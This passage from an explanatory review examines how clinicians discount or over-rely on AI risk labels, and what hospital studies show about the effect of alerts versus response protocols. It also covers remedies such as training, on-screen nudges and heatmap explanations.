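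Some of the 41% gap may be justified. The AI drew partly on diagnoses and prescriptions that the physicians had already read about, so its result, unlike the dipstick result, was not entirely new evidence. But the overlap was small, because the AI did not use the patients' current symptoms, which were the main clue in the descriptions. An overlap this small can't explain why a third of the group barely responded.

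### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Radiologists also discount AI, even when most of them think well of it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities for various abnormalities, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. They gave their own probabilities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers judged these answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

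The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy. Their estimates were 18% closer to the AI's probabilities when they could see them, so they did not ignore it. Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information:

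log odds after = 0.26 × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + 0.88 × log odds before

If the two sources were independent, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI's output justifies multiplying the odds by four. The estimate should rise to 50%, but with these weights it rises only to about 30%.

Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make radiologists less accurate, because their readings would still move in the right direction. But the AI did make their readings worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

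Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 60%, and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI usually gives about 50% for X-rays that look this suspicious to the radiologist, the radiologist should lower the estimate. But if only 15% of all patients have the abnormality, a radiologist who treats the two sources as independent would raise the estimate, because 30% is above that average. In 22.5% of the readings, treating the sources as independent would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

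The Danish physicians made the same mistake in a second part of their survey, where they saw both an AI result and a dipstick result for three more patients. Some read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or no information. They should have changed their estimates about seven percentage points less than physicians who read that the two results were independent, but both groups changed them by almost the same amount. Huang and colleagues found that, among patients with the same symptoms, adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions. A doctor can therefore give a kidney label too little weight and still double-count the urine albumin already included in it.

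### AI flags in breast screening

Clinicians also seem to discount AI labels in routine care. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. Radiologists then discussed the flagged examinations and decided whom to recall for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer. The last column is calculated from those two figures.

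| Who flagged the examination | Women recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

In a study led by Karin Dembrower, radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI a third as often as women flagged by one radiologist, but found twice as many cancers per 1,000 AI flags. Dembrower considered the lower recall rate part of the study's most important finding, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

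These figures suggest that the radiologists dismissed too many of the AI's flags, but a high cancer rate among recalled women could also mean that the radiologists were good at picking out the correct flags. To find out, the researchers still had to follow the women who were not recalled and see how many had cancer.

### Labels that few physicians opened

Clinicians may not look at a risk estimate at all. In a randomised trial at ten primary care clinics around Boston, software calculated the five-year risk of kidney failure for patients with chronic kidney disease and recommended tests and referrals. Physicians had to click a link to see the advice, and the software did not interrupt them to show it. The trial included 5,590 patients and lasted a year, but only 57 physicians clicked the link, 122 times in total. If half of the patients were in the software group, that is about one click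 for every 23 patients.

The software did not improve monitoring, and specialist referrals were slightly more common in the group without it. Each physician had patients in both groups, so advice about one patient could have influenced the care of another and hidden a small benefit. But there were so few clicks that any such effect would have been small. The trial provides almost no evidence about whether physicians would have trusted the estimate if they had seen it.

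Placing software inside the patient's record does not guarantee an effect. Zheng, Hui and Yang (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, compared 30 Chinese primary care centres, all of which had training from kidney specialists. Half also got decision support built into the electronic record. After six months, diagnosis of kidney disease had risen by 21 percentage points in the centres with the software and 28 points in those without, and prescribing of kidney-protecting drugs did not clearly differ. The training may have left little for the software to add. By contrast, in a randomised trial described by HCPLive, a system that used ideas from behavioural economics lowered kidney patients' systolic blood pressure, although it did not bring more patients' blood pressure under control.

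None of these trials isolated the effect of visibility, but Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) did in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a study at neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. When the risk was 2% or more, the software randomly showed either a pop-up that interrupted the clinician or a line in the side panel of the record that read "elevated suicide risk score". Hovering over the line opened the same pop-up.

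| | Pop-up | Side panel only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen for suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

The screening rate was about 11 times as high with the pop-up as with the side panel. Walsh and colleagues describe it as 18 times as high, but 18 is the odds ratio. The comparison also favours the pop-up, because clinicians recorded their choice in the pop-up itself, while those with the side panel had to open it first. Documented assessments, a fairer measure, were about six times as common with the pop-up. In the previous year, without either display, clinicians had documented an assessment in 8% of similar visits, so there is no sign that the side panel helped.

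The model, the cut-off and the wording of the pop-up were the same in both groups, so the difference came from whether clinicians had to notice the warning and open it themselves. Clinicians who got the pop-up still declined to screen in more than half of the visits. Only 63 of the 121 visits in which they chose to screen had an assessment in the notes.

### How false alarms lead to alert fatigue

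Pop-ups get attention, but too many cause alert fatigue, which Walsh and colleagues name as their main drawback. The problem is hard to avoid when the predicted event is rare. Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 80% of patients who will have the event and 5% of those who won't. The table shows what happens among 10,000 patients as the event becomes rarer.

| Patients who have the event | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
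|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

The tool is equally good at telling patients apart in every row. From the top row to the bottom, false alarms hardly increase, but true alarms almost disappear because there are fewer patients to detect. If checking an alarm takes two minutes, finding one true alarm takes two and a half minutes in the top row and about two hours in the bottom row.

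Lowering the cut-off to catch more patients also causes more false alarms. Figures from the Los Angeles mammography study, reported in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), imply that treating both intermediate and elevated labels as alarms would triple the number of false alarms compared with treating only elevated labels that way.

An alert can be worth acting on even if it is nearly always false. By the formula for choosing a cut-off, Vanderbilt's 2% cut-off is right if failing to screen a patient who will attempt suicide is 49 times as bad as screening someone needlessly. That seems reasonable when screening means asking a few questions, if asking them can prevent harm. A clinician who ignores such alerts because they are usually wrong is discounting them, but would be right to ignore an alert at 2% risk if the response were a risky drug.

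Clinicians are unlikely to learn this distinction from experience. The 71 clinicians in the Vanderbilt trial had about eight flagged visits each. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so even if the predictions were correct, about three in four of the clinicians would have had no flagged patient attempt suicide within a month. None of the 561 patients had a recorded attempt, although the model's estimates implied about 19 attempts. Screening can hardly explain this difference, since clinicians documented it in only 74 of the 596 visits. Probably either the model overestimated the risk in these clinics or some attempts were missing from the hospital's records.

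The trial lasted six months and only 8% of visits set off either display, so it can't show whether the pop-up would keep working. In four of their 40 comments, clinicians complained that the alert was inappropriate for the patient. Clinicians could well respond less if a clinic added a similar pop-up for every risk model, but the trial didn't test that.

### How over-reliance and discounting can both be real

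The same clinician can discount a tool overall and still make mistakes by following it. Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 80 of them. If the clinician can't tell which 80 and accepts the AI's answer half the time, they will leave 40 of their own errors uncorrected and abandon 10 right answers. An experiment limited to the 20 wrong outputs would show the AI misleading the clinician half the time. But the clinician would make 50 errors in all, compared with 20 if they always followed the AI.

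Experiments with planted errors and experiments with an accurate tool can therefore give opposite impressions of the same behaviour. This difference in design doesn't explain every case of automation bias. The breast screening readers who missed more cancers when the AI missed them seem to have searched less carefully, which is a different problem from accepting advice too often.

The task probably affects which failure is more common. The physicians who treated an invented disease had only a label to go on, and it changed their treatment decisions a great deal. The Danish physicians knew the disease and could judge the symptoms for themselves. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from comparing separate studies that also differed in other ways. The Danish experiment did randomly assign the source of the evidence, and physicians gave an unfamiliar AI less weight than a familiar test.

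Expertise is a less convincing explanation. Researchers can't randomly assign years of practice, so they can only look for correlations. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicts which radiologists benefit from it. In Denmark, physicians who used the AI did not differ clearly from those who ignored it in age or quality of prescribing.

Clinicians who have already formed a view may resist a label that contradicts it. The Danish physicians gave an estimate before they saw any result, which could have made them reluctant to change it. But the dipstick group also gave an estimate first and still responded fully, so an earlier estimate can't fully explain the resistance. The Stanford survey can't show whether deciding first makes physicians resist the AI's advice, because every physician in it made a decision before seeing that advice (Ryan,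 Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*).

In the X-ray experiment, the AI helped radiologists who were unsure but reduced the accuracy of those who were confident that an abnormality was absent. If confident clinicians ignored the AI, we would expect it to have no effect on their accuracy. Some of the apparent harm could be ordinary inconsistency, since a radiologist who gives a very low probability on one reading will often give a less extreme one on the next.

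The effort of checking a label could lead clinicians to discount it as well as over-rely on it, since those who expect a false alarm may dismiss it rather than spend time on it. None of these experiments varied how hard it was to check an output. The Vanderbilt trial varied only the effort needed to see the warning, and having to move the mouse once was enough to make most clinicians miss or ignore it.

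## Whether the label or the care protocol changes what happens on hospital wards

Patients have often done better after hospitals introduced alerts for high-risk patients, but most studies can't show how much the label contributed. When hospitals introduce a label, they usually also choose who gets the alert, train staff and ask for a response such as a bedside review. Researchers usually compare patients who got all of this with patients who got none of it. The label may help because staff learn from it about a danger they had missed. It may also be that the label only determines which patients get extra attention, and that the benefit comes from the attention. If so, a hospital that buys the software without paying for extra nurses may get little benefit.

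### Patients on either side of 65

At Stanford Hospital, a score of 65 on the Epic Deterioration Index triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and physician. Gallo and colleagues studied these alerts with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above a cut-off with patients just below it. Comparing all patients who set off an alert with all those who didn't would be misleading, because the first group was sicker. Near the cut-off, however, who sets off an alert is almost random, since a patient whose score peaks at 64.8 is almost the same as one whose score peaks at 65.1, and a slightly different pulse reading could have swapped them.

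Gallo and colleagues started with 9,938 patients and kept the 963 whose highest score before any emergency was within seven points of the cut-off of 65. They fitted one line to the rate of emergencies below the cut-off and another to the rate above it, giving the most weight to the patients closest to 65. The gap between the two lines at 65 is the estimated effect of the alerts. For example, if the rate climbs steadily from 20% at a score of 58 to 27% just below 65, it should also be about 27% just above 65 without alerts. If it is 17% there, the alerts have lowered it by 10 percentage points.

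An emergency meant a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The table shows the estimated changes at the cut-off.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Any emergency | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Any emergency or death in hospital | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Rapid response call or arrest | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
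| Death in hospital | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |
| Any emergency, among patients whose scores staff never saw | 2.7 (−3.7 to 9.1) |

The first row shows that the programme prevented an emergency for about one in ten patients near the cut-off, although the interval runs from one in five to one in 125. The last row checks the method using patients on wards without the alerts. Crossing 65 should have made no difference there, and Gallo and colleagues found no clear jump.

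The method would fail if staff could control which side of the cut-off a patient landed on, for instance by delaying the entry of an abnormal reading to avoid an alert. Scores would then bunch just below 65, but Gallo and colleagues found no bunching. Patients on the two sides also had similar ages and similar levels of other illness. Crossing the cut-off therefore probably prevented some emergencies.

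The size of the effect is much less certain. The interval nearly reaches zero, and it includes zero when the analysis adds patients more than nine points from the cut-off. The estimate also looks large for a message and a short meeting. The alert was designed so that one in five flagged patients would need the rapid response team or intensive care within the next 6 to 18 hours. If the rate near the cut-off was also 20%, a 10-point reduction would mean the programme prevented half of these emergencies. The real rate was probably higher, because the study counted emergencies over a longer period, but the true effect could easily be smaller than 10 points.

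A rapid response call is also a decision by staff rather than a harm to the patient. A nurse and physician who have just discussed a patient may handle a problem themselves instead of calling the team. That could be better care or a dangerous delay, and the estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show which.

The result comes from one hospital and applies only to patients who score close to 65. Gallo and colleagues point out that staff may notice without an alert that a patient with a much higher score is in trouble, and that a patient with a much lower score may have little risk to reduce.

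Even a perfect estimate would not isolate the label's effect, because several things happened at the cut-off of 65. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan in which a flag appeared in the patient list, a banner in the patient's record explained what "high risk" meant, and a message went to clinicians' phones. Staff were then to examine the patient and meet to go through a checklist. It covered the likely reason for the decline, vital signs, oxygen needs, access to a vein, the patient's wishes about resuscitation, changes to care, and what to do if the patient got worse. The median age of patients near the cut-off was 76, and such a conversation might help many medical-ward patients of that age, whatever prompted it.

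Holdsworth and colleagues hid the score from clinicians because the model was only moderately good at telling patients apart. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.70, so a patient who had the event scored higher than one who did not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers worried that staff would read too much into the difference between scores of, say, 70 and 80. The Stanford study therefore tested the word "high" together with an accuracy figure, an interruption and a checklist.

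### A programme that hid the label from the ward

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, did not show its alerts to ward staff. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme in 19 hospitals in northern California. Software calculated each patient's risk every hour and raised an alert when the chance of death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours reached 8%. Two pilot hospitals had shown the scores to clinicians on a dashboard, but Kaiser hid them in the other 19 to avoid alert fatigue.

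The alerts went to specially trained remote nurses, who reviewed the patient's record and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and called the physician, who could start emergency treatment, request a palliative care consultation, or do both. The remote nurses kept following the patient and checked that staff completed the steps. Each hospital had rapid response nurses on duty around the clock with no patients of their own, so the program required much more staffing than on-screen alerts alone.

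Kaiser introduced the programme hospital by hospital between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues could therefore compare patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals running the programme with patients who reached it at hospitals that had not yet started.

| | Programme running | Programme not running |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
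| Died within 30 days of reaching the threshold | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjustment for illness, age, time trends and other differences, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). Among patients who never reached the threshold, the risk hardly changed (0.97, 0.93 to 1.02). This makes it less likely that care was simply improving for everyone, and suggests that the extra attention to some patients did not harm the rest.

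The study was large and its result precise, but it was not a randomised trial, and practical considerations largely determined the order in which hospitals joined. Escobar and colleagues found no consistent changes in vital sign measurements, treatments or patients' care directives that might explain the lower death rate. They could not rule out a broader change in the hospitals' culture. Kaiser Permanente credits the workflow and close collaboration among staff, as well as the software.

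Kaiser's results suggest that a programme can work without showing a risk label to ward clinicians, who instead heard about the patient from a colleague. The remote nurses still needed the prediction to choose which records to read, because they could not have reviewed every patient every hour. Blythe, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis*, contrast Kaiser's success with the many warning tools that have not improved outcomes, and conclude that the choice of response is crucial. That is plausible, but no one has tested whether Kaiser's programme would do better or worse if ward clinicians saw the label.

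### Risk groups and pages in Toronto

CHARTWatch, at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, sorts patients on the general medicine ward into high, medium and low risk every hour. Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *From compute to care*, explain that a high label triggers a page to the patient's medical team and the charge nurse (who runs the shift). The page identifies the patient as being at high risk of intensive care or death and links to a protocol. Physicians can see every patient's risk group in their handover list.

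Charge nurses and the palliative care team also used the labels. Charge nurses got a list of all risk groups twice a day and used it to assign more experienced nurses to higher-risk patients and to avoid giving one nurse several higher-risk patients. The palliative care team got a daily list of patients newly labelled high risk and asked the patients' physicians whether a consultation would help. A high label could therefore lead to a patient getting a more experienced nurse even if the physician ignored the page.

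Staff fairly often followed the protocol, which called for vital signs every four hours, or about six times a day. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that the share of alerted patients who had at least four measurements rose from 65% in the first months to 74% about a year later. The pages missed many patients. Of those who died or went to intensive care, 57% had a high label at some point, but 42% never rose above medium.

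Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared deaths on the ward before and after CHARTWatch, and did the same for heart, kidney and lung wards that did not use it. The SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, gives the results:

| Wards | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with CHARTWatch | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
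| Heart, kidney and lung, without it | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a 26% reduction, but this figure covers only general medicine. Deaths also fell somewhat on the other wards. Dividing the ratio for general medicine (0.74) by the ratio for the other wards (0.89) gives 0.83, a 17% reduction beyond the change elsewhere, with a rough 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.32. The study is therefore compatible with a large benefit or none. The SGEM adds that the result would lose statistical significance if only seven patients had had a different outcome. The pandemic began a few months before the end of the first period and continued throughout the second. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in the company that acquired CHARTWatch.

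The study's death count is also hard to interpret because it excluded patients receiving palliative care. If the daily list led more dying patients to choose palliative care, the count would fall even if nobody lived longer, though the change could still be good care. Kaiser's programme also encouraged palliative consultations, but Escobar and colleagues counted all deaths within 30 days.

### The same index with a different response

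RWJBarnabas Health, a group of 11 hospitals in New Jersey, uses the same Epic index as Stanford but sends the alert to different people. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes green, yellow and red bands, with yellow starting at 30 and red at about 60. A red score sends a notification straight to the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient is already in intensive care or has had a rapid response alert in the past six hours.

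According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. After adjustment, the odds of death were 18% lower. The share of these patients' stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

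The meaning of the rise in rapid response calls depends on the protocol. In New Jersey, a call was the intended response to a red label, so more calls meant the programme was working. At Stanford, a call was one of the emergencies the programme was meant to prevent. Pooling the two studies to estimate the Epic index's effect on these calls would therefore make no sense.

The researchers think the lower death rate came from a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and notifications to the team. One of them, Stephen O'Mahony, credits "the partnership around the algorithm". The published figures compare patients before and after the whole programme, so they can't show whether the partnership mattered more than the algorithm. Other changes in the hospitals could also have contributed to the lower death rate.

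### Randomised trials of warnings

Randomised trials give better evidence that warnings can save lives. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an AI that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and identifies hospital patients at high risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Physicians in the intervention group received an AI report and warning messages about high-risk patients. This significantly reduced deaths from any cause within 90 days, to 3.6% of patients in that group.

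Because the trial was randomised, healthier patients or a general improvement in care are much less likely to explain the difference. The trial also comes closer to testing a label than the Kaiser study does, because its intervention centred on information for physicians rather than a new team of nurses. But like the kidney-test surveys, it compared a warning with no warning, so it can't separate the effect of the label from the effects of the prediction behind it or the message that delivered it.

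NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use or not use an early warning system that checks nurses' routine documentation for signs of trouble. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, a relative reduction of about 42%. This is much larger than Kaiser's reduction, and with only 74 units, chance differences between them could have exaggerated it. The trial is still good evidence that a warning system can help, but it also compared a system with no system.

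Escobar and colleagues report that in a smaller trial led by Marin Kollef, patients whose alerts clinicians could see had shorter hospital stays than patients whose alerts stayed hidden, but were no less likely to die or need intensive care. They also describe a hospital that automated the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), where outcomes did not improve and nurses largely ignored the score. Differences in the response could explain why some warnings helped and others didn't, but so could differences in the predictions, the patients or the size of the trials.

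### A widely used index that a free score beat

A hospital's choice of software is a poor guide to how accurate its labels are. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores at Yale New Haven and found that NEWS, which a nurse can add up without a computer, was more accurate than the Epic index, the most widely available AI warning score. The table shows each score's AUC and how long before the event it typically reached its high cut-off, counting missed events as zero hours.

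| Score | Type | AUC | Median warning at the high cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | AI | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points system | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points system | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points system | 0.757 | 5 hours |

The gap in AUC between NEWS and the Epic index is small, but it amounts to many patients. The published counts imply that, at the matched moderate cut-offs, NEWS would have caught 370 more deteriorating patients than the Epic index while flagging about 6,200 fewer patients overall. At the high cut-offs, NEWS would have caught about 2,300 more deteriorating patients but flagged about 13,500 more patients overall. The longer warning also matters, because an hour leaves little time to hold a meeting and change a patient's treatment.

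FDA clearance did not guarantee an advantage either. The Rothman Index, which the FDA had cleared, was about as accurate as NEWS overall but gave much less warning at the high cut-off. The FDA had not cleared the Epic index. Clinicians can't tell from a "high risk" label whether a free points system such as NEWS would have been a better guide.

An independent team should repeat the comparison because some of the researchers helped develop the tool that performed best. They had less to gain from a good result for NEWS, although the Epic index competes with their score. Rapid response nurses at four of the seven hospitals also received mobile alerts during the study, so some correct warnings may have looked like false alarms because treatment succeeded.

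If the Stanford and New Jersey programmes really helped patients, they did so with one of the less accurate scores in the comparison, which fits the view that the response matters a good deal. The same checklist might have worked as well or better with NEWS as the trigger, but no one appears to have tested this.

### How to isolate the label

The most direct test would vary the label and the protocol separately. A hospital would randomly assign patients who reach the cut-off to one of four kinds of care:

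| | No required response | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Label hidden | Usual care | A nurse reviews the patient, but nobody sees the label |
| Label shown | Staff see "high risk" and decide what to do | Staff see "high risk" and must hold a review |

Comparing the two rows would show what the label adds, with and without a protocol, and comparing the two columns would show what the protocol adds. The label might help only when staff have to respond to it, or the review might work just as well without the label.

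Hiding the label completely would be difficult, because a ward nurse who sees a colleague arrive to check on a patient will probably guess that the software has flagged that patient. The hospital could make these visits less revealing by also reviewing some lower-risk patients at random. Staff would also care for patients in different groups at the same time and might apply what they learned from one group to another, so it could be better to assign whole wards to each group rather than individual patients.

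To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in emergencies from 20% to 15%, such a trial would need about 900 patients in each group. Only 771 patients reached a score of 65 on the four Stanford wards in 22 months, so several hospitals would have to take part. Detecting a difference in deaths would usually take many more patients.

The hospital could also vary the cut-off at random. If the software assigned each patient a cut-off of 60, 65 or 70, chance would decide whether a patient whose score peaked at 67 set off an alert. This would measure the effect over a range of scores instead of only at 65. But if the checklist moved with the alert, the result would still be the combined effect of the label and the checklist. To isolate the label, the hospital would have to require a review of every patient who reached 65 and vary only the score at which the word "high" appears. Some patients who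 peaked at 62 would then have the label without a review, and some who peaked at 67 would have a review without the label.

Stanford originally planned to alert physicians first and add nurses later, ward by ward. That design could show whether including nurses helps, but physicians would have had both the label and the checklist from the start.

### When the model or the cut-off changes

Regression discontinuity works best when the model and the cut-off stay the same. Hospitals often change both for good reasons, but this can invalidate the method. Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) explain in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* that the standard version assumes one patient's treatment has no effect on another patient. If a hospital updates its model with data from earlier patients, the treatment those patients received can change the next patient's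 score.

Pou-Prom and colleagues worry that retraining CHARTWatch could make it worse by creating a feedback loop. Suppose alerts lead to early treatment for patients with a fast pulse, and they recover. A model retrained on their records would underestimate the danger of a fast pulse, so the next patient with the same pulse would score below the cut-off and miss the treatment. Retraining also undermines the comparison at the cut-off, because two patients who both score 64 under different versions of the model may not be alike.

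Moving the cut-off causes a similar problem. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues simulated a heart disease prevention programme with room for 30% of patients. It first referred everyone with a predicted ten-year risk above 10%, then adjusted the cut-off after every 100 patients until it settled at about 18%. A patient with a 15% risk would get a referral early in the programme but not later, because the cut-off depended partly on the risks of earlier patients.

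If a hospital changes its cut-off only once, researchers can analyse the periods before and after separately. With frequent updates, each period would contain too few patients to analyse separately. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues propose calculating the score that every patient would have had under each version of the model and cut-off, then comparing patients with similar sets of scores. In their simulated programme, the estimated effect on attendance was 24.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.3 to 28.8), close to the true value of 24.7. They have tested the method only in simulations, and a hospital could use it only if it had kept every old version of its model.

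Blythe and colleagues suggest replacing the cut-off with a ranking of patients by risk, so that staff can start at the top and work down as far as time allows. They object that a cut-off can lead to different treatment for two very similar patients. Junior doctors on night shifts had also told them that they struggled to decide which of many alerts to answer first, and ranking could help with that. But it would make the effect of the prediction harder to study. Whether a doctor reached a particular patient would depend on how sick everyone else was that night, and researchers could no longer compare patients on either side of a fixed cut-off.

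## What reduces over-reliance on risk labels

Several remedies have made clinicians less likely to follow wrong AI advice in experiments, but none used a label that predicts a future event, such as kidney decline or a ward emergency. The most similar experiments used categories of breast cancer suspicion and flags on X-rays. The trials of training and on-screen prompts used written diagnostic advice from chatbots.

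A good remedy also has to leave clinicians willing to follow correct advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% without a language model to 82.6% with one. Physicians kept their answer 65% of the time when they were right on their own and the model was wrong, and switched 64% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right.

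Making clinicians more suspicious of all AI answers could therefore do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a clinician accepted the AI's answer in half of 100 disagreements, although the AI was right in 80. If a warning cut acceptance to a quarter, the clinician would keep five more correct answers of their own but leave 20 more of their own errors uncorrected.

### Training clinicians to question the AI

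Training should help if clinicians over-rely on AI because they don't realise how it can go wrong. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial in Pakistan in which every physician first completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

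The 44 physicians then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. A randomly chosen half got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave the first group an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second group 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors did no harm in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where they appeared.

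Physicians in the trial still lost 14 points when given wrong advice, even after a 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same amount or much more.

The 14-point difference is also an overestimate of how much the errors misled physicians, because the comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores. A physician who ignored the wrong advice and worked alone would still have tended to score lower than that group. To measure the value of training, researchers would have to randomly assign some physicians to take the course only after the test, and include some cases without AI.

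Narrower training may be more useful. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan recommends teaching radiologists how AI commonly fails and reviewing cases in which they disagreed with it. The team did not test this recommendation. For risk labels, it could mean teaching nurses which signs the score leaves out and how often a red alert has been right on their ward.

### Warnings beside the advice

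The Pakistani team next tried to make physicians more careful when they read the advice. In Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors.

Half of the physicians also saw a two-part nudge, a prompt that steers people without restricting their choices. The first part reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians realistic expectations. The second rated the recommendation for each case with a number and a traffic light, based on the average score from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

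This is good evidence that an on-screen cue can improve decisions when some of the advice is wrong, but weaker evidence that the cue made physicians think harder. The traffic light showed them whether other models cast doubt on the recommendation in each case, and a physician could have done better just by following it. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

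The traffic light may also work less well on a model's own mistakes. The researchers planted the errors, and a competent model has a fair chance of spotting planted errors. But language models learn from similar material, so they may share some of their natural mistakes, and the light would then be green for a wrong answer. A physician who had learned to rely on the light could be more confident in that answer than one who had never seen it.

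The nearest equivalent for a risk label would be to tell staff when two tools disagree, such as when a patient scores high on the Epic index but low on NEWS2. Disagreement could be a reason to examine the patient, though agreement would prove little because nobody can look up whether a patient will deteriorate tomorrow. These notices would also give staff on a busy ward another message to read.

### Explaining the AI's answer

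Explanations could show clinicians when an AI reached its answer for a bad reason. Sarah Jabbour's 2023 experiment tested this idea. In it, biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy on patients with respiratory failure. Some randomly chosen clinicians also saw image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model. According to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the biased models and gave no meaningful protection against them. With the standard model, clinicians' accuracy was 2.9 percentage points above the baseline without explanations and 4.4 points above it with them.

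In Pesapane's study in Milan, radiologists followed deliberately altered AI categories less often when they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. Six radiologists read the same 200 mammograms first without AI, then with its categories, and finally with both categories and heatmaps. When an altered category appeared before they had made their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. AuntMinnieEurope also reports an adjusted odds ratio of 0.56, a smaller reduction than the 0.38 calculated from the raw percentages.

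Heatmaps may account for only part of the reduction in over-reliance. Every radiologist used them in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice. Although the rounds were at least a month apart, the radiologists may have remembered some cases or learned to distrust the AI.

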